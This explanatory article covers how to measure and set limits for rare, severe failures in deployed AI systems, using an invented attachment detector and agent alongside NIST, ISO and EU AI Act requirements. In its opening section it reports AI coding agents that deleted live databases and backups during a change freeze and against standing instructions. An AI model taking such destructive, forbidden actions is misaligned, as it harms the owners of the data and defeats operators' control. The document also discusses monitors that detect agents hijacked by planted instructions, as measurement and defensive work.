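# Metrics and testing for rare, high-impact failures in deployed AI systems

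## What a rare, high-impact failure is and how to state it

An AI system fails when it produces an output or takes an action that breaks a stated requirement, whatever the cause. Most failures do little harm, such as a badly formatted table or a wrong date that the reader spots. A rare, high-impact failure is very unlikely in any single use but does great harm when it happens. Ordinary tests seldom find one, because they cover a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while a widely used system may handle millions in a day. Engineers faced this problem in aircraft, nuclear plants and telephone networks long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for describing such failures comes from their work.

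Recent examples come from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has machine-written summaries of two similar cases. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a server migration in which an assistant's commands destroyed the live infrastructure and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar loss at a rental management platform, which then had a 30-hour outage. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits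 to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had standing instructions against destructive commands.

None of these news reports can be used to calculate a rate, because they don't include the number of tasks that agents finished without deleting anything.

### Failure, severity and exposure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault (say, two databases with confusingly similar names) leads to an error, which is a wrong state inside the system (a plan to delete the wrong database). A failure occurs only when the error affects the service the user receives. Many errors never cause a failure. In this example, a permission check that blocks the delete command would prevent one.

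They also count a service as failed when it meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters for AI because nobody writes a complete specification for a general assistant. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, define failure as any deviation from expected performance and add that its meaning varies by domain. Somebody therefore has to write down the expected performance before testers can count failures.

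The definition of failure can change both a model's measured failure rate and how it compares with other models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several language models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, repeating each prompt 100 times in the main setting, and had another model label every answer. When he counted only harmful answers as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5,361 times per 100,000 answers and GPT-OSS 20B failed 1,262 times. When he also counted answers that should have been refusals, the rates rose to 19,504 and 1,715. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition applied to the same set of answers.

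Severity is how much harm a failure does, on a stated scale such as money lost or people injured. Avižienis and colleagues suggest criteria for different kinds of harm. For damaged data, the criteria are how far the corruption extends and whether anyone can recover from it. The deletions of 2026 were much worse because the backups needed for recovery were lost too. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

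Exposure is the number of uses, hours or miles over which a failure could occur, and the failure rate is failures divided by exposure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a vendor has 5,000 machines in the field, such a fault will cause an error about once a year across them, even though the owner of any one machine is unlikely to see it.

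### A detector and an agent

Two invented systems serve as examples throughout. The first is a detector that screens 1,000,000 email attachments a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate is the share of cases that are of the kind a detector looks for, here 1 in 10,000. A false positive is a harmless attachment that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious one that it lets through. Which error gets which name depends on what the system looks for. In the lending example of Mishra and colleagues, the system looks for qualified applicants, so approving an unqualified one is a false positive. If the system looked for likely defaulters instead, the same approval would be a false negative. Precision, the share of flags that are real threats, depends on the base rate and on the threshold, which is the score above which the detector raises an alert.

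The second system is an AI agent that does 1,000,000 tasks a day and irreversibly deletes data in one task per million. The volume is hypothetical but plausible, given that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of real interactions between people and agents.

Both descriptions contain a claim about how the system is used as well as about the system itself. Engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions in real use the operational profile. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his telephone example, an answered voice call with no pager makes up 0.18 of all operations and a fax call 0.15. A test that draws its cases in those proportions measures the failure rate users will meet. If the proportions are wrong, the measured rate will be wrong too. *Application of Software Reliability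 Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that a large industrial system's reliability in beta testing differed from what its engineers expected, and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile.

Suppose that only one in a thousand of the agent's tasks touches a live database, and that all the deletions happen in those tasks. The overall rate is still one deletion per million tasks, but a customer who uses the agent only for work on live databases faces one per thousand. Littlewood and Strigini warn of this when they write that the reliability of software is always its reliability in a particular environment, and can differ a great deal between users.

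### From a rate to the chance of a bad day

At a rate p per task and n tasks, the expected number of failures is n × p. For the agent that is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one deletion a day. An average of one does not mean one every day, and the chance of at least one takes another step. A single task passes without a deletion with probability 1 − p, which is 0.999999. If the tasks are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so

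P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With the agent's numbers, the chance of a day with no deletions is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The chance of two or more in a day is about 26%, and the chance of a week without any is about one in a thousand.

The formula assumes that every task carries the same risk and that failures in different tasks are independent. The second assumption is doubtful for AI systems, because a million tasks run on the same model, often with the same tools and permissions. Suppose that one faulty update a year causes all 365 deletions in a single day before somebody withdraws it. The yearly average is still one per million tasks, but the chance of a deletion on any given day falls from 63% to about 0.3%.

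Broadwater's version of the calculation assumes independence, and he calls it a first-order approximation. The 63% figure requires that assumption, but the expected count requires only that p is the true average. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a cautious rule: a set of failures that nobody can show to be independent counts as a single failure, and a single failure must never be catastrophic. Attackers deliberately break independence, since someone who finds one attachment that gets past the detector can send it ten thousand times.

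The arithmetic also treats p as known, but in practice testers estimate it from a sample. If 2 tasks out of 1,000 fail in a test, the estimate is 0.2%, but a count that small depends heavily on chance. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the test data by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, a thirtyfold spread. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so if the test tasks did not resemble the real ones, it may be a range around the wrong rate. For rates as low as one per million, even a moderately precise estimate takes a great deal of testing.

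### Why the unit matters

A figure such as "one in a million" is meaningless without a unit, such as hours or demands. Littlewood and Strigini choose the measure to suit the system's job. They use a rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a protection system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they prefer the probability of failure per demand. Where there is a natural mission, they use the probability of completing it without failure. Where the loss grows with the length of the outage, as with an airline's reservation system, they use availability.

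The detector is a protection system, and each malicious attachment is a demand on it. Suppose it misses 10 of the 100 malicious attachments that arrive in a day. It then fails on one demand in ten, but on only one in 100,000 of all attachments screened, which looks excellent. The per-attachment rate improves whenever harmless mail increases, even if the same number of malicious attachments get through.

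The agent's one deletion per million tasks can also look harmless or alarming, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Irreversible deletions by the same agent |
|---|---|
| One command, at 50 commands per task | 1 in 50 million |
| One task | 1 in 1 million |
| One year, for a customer with 1,000 tasks a day | 31% chance of at least one |
| One day, for the whole service | 63% chance of at least one |

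All four rows are correct, though the last two assume that failures are independent and that risk is spread evenly across tasks. Vendors will tend to use the rows near the top of the table in their brochures, but a customer deciding whether to buy needs the third row.

A unit can also mislead when the danger does not grow in proportion to it. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* compares two aircraft systems that both fail catastrophically once per billion flight hours on an airplane that makes 10-hour flights. The first system's hazard grows with the length of the flight, while the second's is the same on every flight, as it would be for a part that matters only at landing. On an airplane that makes 2-hour flights, the first system still fails once per billion hours, but the second fails five times per billion because the same hazard per flight is spread over a fifth of the hours.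 Littlewood and Strigini note that safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. Similarly, an agent that is dangerous only when it connects to a database would look safer per hour if its sessions got longer.

### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Two agents that each complete 99% of a million daily tasks correctly can have very different expected losses. Suppose all 10,000 of the first agent's daily failures are formatting errors that cost $2 each to fix. Its expected loss is $20,000 a day. If the second agent makes 9,999 of the same errors and one irreversible deletion, at an assumed cost of $500,000, its expected loss is about $520,000 a day, 26 times as much. A test of 1,000 tasks would find about ten formatting errors in each agent but would have roughly one chance in a thousand of catching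 the second agent's deletion.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates. They score an agent's safety by risk, which is the probability that a task violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of a violation. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would otherwise look fine.

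The formula is sound, but its severity scale rates the worst violation only four times as high as the mildest, so it cannot represent harms that differ by orders of magnitude. If a judge graded each formatting error as low severity and the deletion as high, the risk would be 0.0025 for the first agent and 0.00250075 for the second. Measuring severity in money or injuries can capture such differences, but when a few enormous losses dominate the total, even the expected loss is hard to estimate.

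### Writing the statement

The tolerable rate should fall as severity rises. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European rules for aircraft that take off vertically, which accept about one minor failure per thousand flight hours but only one catastrophic failure per billion. The catastrophic limit is reasonable given how many hours a fleet flies. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

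The same reasoning can be reversed to set a tolerable rate for the agent. If its operator will accept a 10% chance of any irreversible deletion in a year, and the agent does 365 million tasks in that year, the tolerable rate is about 3 per 10 billion tasks. The actual rate is more than 3,000 times higher. Choosing an extreme figure without such a calculation can make a requirement stricter than is justified. Avižienis and colleagues cite an American air traffic control project that began with a limit of 3 seconds of complete outage a year. The new contract of 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes.

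They ask a specification to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for stated classes of faults and a given environment of use. With the unit made explicit, that becomes a sentence with five blanks: under these *conditions*, this *event*, with harm of this *severity*, happens no more often than this *tolerable rate* per *unit*. Filled in for the two examples, with illustrative limits:

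| Part | Agent | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deletes data that the user did not ask it to delete | Delivers a malicious attachment to an inbox |
| Severity | Permanent loss, with no usable backup | Attacker can run code on an employee's computer |
| Unit | Task | Malicious attachment received |
| Conditions | Customers' real mix of tasks, current model version, write access to live databases | Current mail traffic, including attackers who adapt to the detector |
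| Tolerable rate | 3 per 10 billion | 1 per 100 |

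## What risk frameworks and laws require to be measured

The tolerable rates in that table are illustrative, and there are no official rates to replace them. Aviation has numerical limits on failure, but the frameworks and laws for AI mostly prescribe a process in which the company chooses a measurement, records the result and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some name a kind of metric, but none of those described below sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test cases.

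### The NIST framework

NIST, the US government's standards institute, released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in January 2023. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) chapter lists what organisations should achieve under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Two parts of the map function prepare for measurement. Under MAP 1.5, an organisation documents how much risk it will tolerate. This can be a number, but NIST does not supply one. Under MAP 5.1, the organisation documents the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as past uses and public incident reports.

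Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for the most significant risks first and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. For the AI agent, that means starting with irreversible deletions, even though formatting errors are far easier to count. Documenting gaps is especially useful for rare failures, because if a test report doesn't mention deletions, a reader can't tell whether the testers found none or never looked for them.

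NIST's MEASURE 2.3 calls for measurements under conditions similar to deployment. MEASURE 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and for a record of where its results may not generalise. An operational profile would partly meet these provisions, though NIST does not prescribe one.

MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a limit on failures. The organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety and shows that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". It must also show that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. Residual risk is the risk left after the organisation has applied its controls. MANAGE 1.4 has the organisation document this risk for buyers and users.

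MEASURE 2.6 calls for a demonstration that is hard to give when the risk tolerance is very low. An operator that accepts only 3 deletions per 10 billion tasks cannot show with an ordinary test that its system meets that limit. It could record the risk as unmeasurable under MEASURE 1.1, but it would then lack the demonstration for MEASURE 2.6. NIST does not resolve this conflict, and it states that the framework is not a checklist.

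NIST devotes one sentence each to security and fairness. The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience under MEASURE 2.7, and fairness and bias under MEASURE 2.11, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. NIST names no metric for either, so a two-page memo and a year of simulated attacks could both count as an evaluation of security.

Under MEASURE 2.13, the organisation evaluates whether its metrics work and documents the answer. This matters because the gap between two models' failure rates in Broadwater's experiment changed severalfold depending on how failure was defined. To check the attachment detector's metrics, analysts could re-examine a sample of the attachments that testers had labelled harmless.

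Under MEASURE 3.2, an organisation should consider other ways of tracking a risk when no adequate metric exists. The agent's operator could count near misses, such as delete commands that a permission check blocked. However, an organisation could still follow MEASURE 3.2 if it considered tracking near misses and decided against it.

NIST also recommends testing before release and regularly afterwards, and reporting the uncertainty of the results, but it does not specify a confidence level. A revision of the framework was still in progress in August 2026. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The measurement subcategories described here do not mention those subjects.

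### What NIST added in 2026

Two years after the framework appeared, practitioners were still unsure how to carry out this kind of measurement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on three NIST workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI after release. One found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. These anonymous remarks don't show how common the problems are, but the literature review found similar complaints.

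NIST's work on pre-release testing deals with method. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) requests comments on draft practices for testing language models and acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical models that estimate how hard each test question is and separate the sources of variation in a score. These models help an evaluator report how uncertain a result is, but they do not help a company decide how low a failure rate it needs.

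Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), leaves even the design of the test to the organisation and provides a four-stage method for building customised assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST also runs some tests itself. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on exclusive data. Developers cannot train a model on the answers because they don't have the data.

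The NIST draft most relevant to the attachment detector is a profile on AI and cybersecurity. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that this draft covers AI used to improve cyber defences, and that NIST kept the profile's outcomes flexible to suit many kinds of organisation.

US guidance from late 2026 often uses "super intelligence" where earlier texts used "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore concerns current AI agents, and contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. A framework for bank examiners from the US bank regulator OCC (2026) uses the same term and has sections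 on testing, performance monitoring and risk tiers.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and reviews. It requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, when to do so, and which methods will give valid results. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk and builds on the general risk standard ISO 31000. Neither standard sets a failure rate or a sample size.

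In practice, ISO/IEC 42001 differs from NIST's framework in that an outside body can certify an organisation against it. Certification gives customers some assurance that the process exists, but it does not show that failures, such as an agent deleting data, are rare. A certified organisation could tolerate a high failure rate, provided that it measured and reviewed the risk as the standard requires.

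Standards that are more technical do name metrics. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 for an overview of metrics for classifiers, systems like the detector that sort cases into categories. That standard can help two companies calculate a metric in the same way, but they still have to decide what score is good enough.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, places its main testing duties on providers of high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Article 9 requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined before testing begins. The provider chooses the thresholds, but they must suit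 the system's intended purpose.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and security throughout the system's life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. It must also protect the system, where appropriate, against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. The article sets no numerical limit, but it instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

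A declared metric may not be informative. If the attachment detector were high-risk, its provider might declare that it fails on one attachment in 100,000, even though it misses one malicious attachment in ten. The detector probably falls outside these duties, however, because a recital to the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" that make a critical infrastructure system high-risk.

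According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives as one reason the late preparation of technical standards, which companies had counted on for practical ways to comply. Providers must still plan to monitor their systems after sale. The original Act envisaged a binding template for these plans, but the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template instead, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains.

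Article 73 of the Act as adopted requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports give authorities a count of failures but don't show how often the systems were used, so authorities would need usage data from the provider to calculate a failure rate.

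A separate part of the Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold determines which models the rules cover and doesn't measure how often they fail. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

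### The Code of Practice and state laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and state which tiers they will accept. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a label such as "moderate" is also allowed, so a company can comply without calculating a probability.

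American states have focused on what large developers disclose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify a probability.

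The audit requirement in Illinois SB 315 concerns process. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but can check a failure rate only if the developer's framework contains one.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies' own risk frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and the company commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's staff test the model on relevant tasks, and an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

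A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice such help, but it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

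OpenAI applied the safeguards without waiting for proof that ChatGPT agent had the capability. Its decision did not depend on a measured probability that the model had the capability or that someone would use it to do harm. Similarly, the aviation rule described earlier requires engineers to treat failures as connected until someone shows that they are independent. Anthropic had made a comparable decision in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

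Capability thresholds are a reasonable basis for decisions when the possible harm is enormous and no test can estimate its rate. But the outcome depends on the quality of the testing, because testers who give a model poor tools or too little time may wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. Thresholds also concern what a model can do under test, while the rate of harm depends on who uses the model, how often, and how well the safeguards work.

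The instruments leave most of the numbers to the companies they cover:

| Instrument | Metric | Limit on failures | Sample size | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Organisation chooses | Organisation's own risk tolerance | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Organisation chooses | Organisation's own criteria | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider defines before testing | Provider's own probabilistic threshold | None | None |
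| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider chooses and declares accuracy metrics | "Appropriate" level | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art protocols | None | None | 10^25 training operations, for coverage |
| AI Act, Article 73 | None | None | None | Reports within 2 to 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory defines risk tiers | Signatory's own criteria | None | Deadlines for incident reports |
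| California SB 53 | Developer sets thresholds | None | None | More than 50 people or $1 billion, for severity |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability tests | Threshold in words | None | None for probability |

### A measurement plan for the attachment detector

A company can supply the missing numbers itself. The plan below keeps the detector's tolerable miss rate of one in 100 malicious attachments, and the other figures are illustrative. The right-hand column gives the part of NIST's framework that each entry addresses.

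| Item | Entry | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Malicious attachments delivered, divided by malicious attachments received | MEASURE 1.1 |
| Limit | 1 per 100, fixed before the test | MAP 1.5, MEASURE 2.6 |
| Sample | 3,000 consecutive malicious attachments, about 30 days of mail | MEASURE 2.3 |
| Pass rule | No more than 20 missed | MEASURE 2.6 |
| False alarms | No more than 1 per 10,000 harmless attachments, or about 100 a day; analysts review every flag for 7 days | MEASURE 1.1 |
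| Conditions | The company's own mail, the current detector and a fixed threshold; repeat after any change to either | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 |
| Security | Testers who adapt to the detector try to get files past it; report separately, with the number of attempts | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Groups | Both error rates by language of email and type of file | MEASURE 2.11 |
| Check on the labels | Rescan delivered attachments after 7 days with newer threat data; two analysts label a shared sample | MEASURE 2.13 |
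| Not measured | Malicious files that the detector, the rescan and users all miss; track through security incidents | MEASURE 1.1, 3.2 |
| Decision | Head of security withholds the release if the detector breaks either limit | MANAGE 1.1 |

The pass rule is stricter than the limit because a weak detector can pass by luck. A detector that misses 1 in 100 would average 30 misses in 3,000. If the company allowed 30, a detector that was slightly too weak would pass about half the time. With a maximum of 20, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1% has less than a 4% chance of passing. The drawback is that a good detector, with a true miss rate of 0.5%, would still fail about 8% of the time.

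These percentages assume that misses are independent. If an attacker sends the same file 50 times, one weakness can cause 50 misses, so the company should also report how many distinct files got through. The measured miss rate is probably too low, because the rescan will miss some malicious files too.

The same template would not work for the agent. Its tolerable rate is 3 deletions per 10 billion tasks, and running 10 billion tasks at a million a day would take more than 27 years. Its operator would have to list irreversible deletion as a risk that direct testing cannot measure, and look for other evidence.

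### Are process requirements too vague?

The case against process requirements is that a company can meet them without having a safe system. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* divides the duties in that article into yes/no checks and matters of judgement. The yes/no checks include whether the provider has documented its accuracy and error rates. The matters of judgement include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. A provider whose detector missed 10% of malicious attachments could have complete documentation and still argue that its accuracy was appropriate.

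Regulators may struggle to refute that argument because the meaning of "appropriate" is unsettled. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests of which safeguards count as appropriate and state of the art. These tests could make judgements more consistent, but a company and a regulator could both apply them honestly and still disagree about whether one miss in ten was acceptable.

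Defenders of flexible rules reply that no single number suits all uses. One miss per 100 may be tolerable for an email detector with other defences behind it, but one irreversible deletion per 100 tasks would make an agent useless. NIST did not expect its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* to contain specific recommendations on methods, because the field is changing so quickly. TechNet's *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025) welcomed that flexibility, though TechNet represents technology companies that would have to meet any fixed requirements. Rao and colleagues likewise found that monitoring varies with the use, and that this makes common tools hard to build.

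A fixed legal limit can also give providers the wrong incentive if its unit is poorly chosen. For example, a provider could meet a limit on failures per attachment screened just by screening more harmless attachments.

These are good reasons not to impose one failure rate on every AI system, but they don't justify leaving the rate out of a particular system's test plan. Article 9 already suggests a compromise, in which the provider sets a numerical threshold before testing. Regulators could also require providers to publish the unit, the sample size and the pass rule. For narrow uses with a long record, regulators could set the limit themselves, as aviation authorities do. An auditor who thought a 1% miss rate too high for the detector could then challenge the limit openly, and would in any case have to fail a detector that missed 21 of 3,000 attachments.

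## Measuring the accuracy of a detector when threats are rare

The plan for the attachment detector sets separate limits on missed threats and false alarms, because a single accuracy figure measures neither. When only one attachment in 10,000 is malicious, a detector can classify 99.9% of attachments correctly and still raise about ten false alarms for every threat it catches.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

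Besides false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), a detector produces true positives (TP), the malicious files it flags, and true negatives (TN), the harmless files it lets through. Three ratios summarise the counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real threats that the detector flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless files that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged files that are real threats

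Lowering the detector's threshold flags more files, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, because the extra files look less suspicious than the ones already flagged.

Suppose the detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of a day's 100 malicious files it flags 99. Of the 999,900 harmless files it flags about 1,000. Precision is therefore 99 / 1,099, or about 9%. In general, with a base rate b,

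precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate).

| Case | Threats flagged per day | Harmless files flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99 of 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Perfect recall | 100 of 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False positive rate ten times lower | 99 of 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Base rate ten times lower | 9.9 of 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, but a tenfold cut in the false positive rate raises it to about 50%. In the last row, the detector is unchanged, but precision falls because attackers sent fewer files. A vendor's precision figure from one customer may therefore be badly wrong for another. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, as long as both customers receive similar kinds of files.

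### The base-rate argument

Neglecting the base rate is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this idea to computer security. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

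He then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a recall of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% are real. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall.

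Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that engineers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. When he checked published results against his requirement, several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, but he doubted that their results would generalise.

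He acknowledges that his base rate is an assumption. He also assumes that operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, relying on studies of power stations and other industrial plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The arithmetic still applies to any rare target, such as a wanted face in a crowd.

### Why accuracy and ROC curves mislead

Overall accuracy is the share of files that the detector classifies correctly. The detector above makes about 1,001 errors a day, so its accuracy is 99.90%. A program that never flags anything makes only 100 errors and has an accuracy of 99.99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can be 99% accurate without detecting any true cases.

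A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold changes. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless file. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because neither axis depends on the base rate, the curve looks the same whether threats are common or rare.

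The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use. The plan for the attachment detector allows 100 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 0.01%, so only the first ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis matters. For example, two detectors could have ROC curves made of straight lines. The first reaches 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.01% and then climbs slowly, for an AUROC of 0.95. The second reaches 99% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, for an AUROC of 0.99. At 100 false alarms a day, the first catches 90 of the 100 threats, while the second catches about one despite its higher AUROC.

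*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the effect on real detectors, which examine an agent's record of tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its threshold was chosen to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If half the sessions were attacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 80%. Precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions closely resembled attacks.

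A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, makes this problem visible. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that readers of ROC plots draw the wrong conclusion from a low false positive rate when harmless cases greatly outnumber threats. A detector that guesses at random is expected to have an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) about equal to the base rate, compared with an AUROC of 0.5. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a comparison of tools that look for malicious circuits hidden in chips, reports an AUPRC of 0.637. Only 0.63% of the circuit elements were malicious, so this is 101 times the score expected from guessing.

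*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not always the better measure when classes are unbalanced, although many researchers now treat it that way. AUROC rises by the same amount whichever ranking mistake between neighbouring scores is corrected, whereas AUPRC rises more for corrections among the highest scores. AUPRC therefore suits a team that can investigate only the top few alerts, but is less suitable if the team's main fear is a disastrous miss, because the threats it misses are those with low scores. *A Closer Look* also shows that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and classes are very unbalanced.

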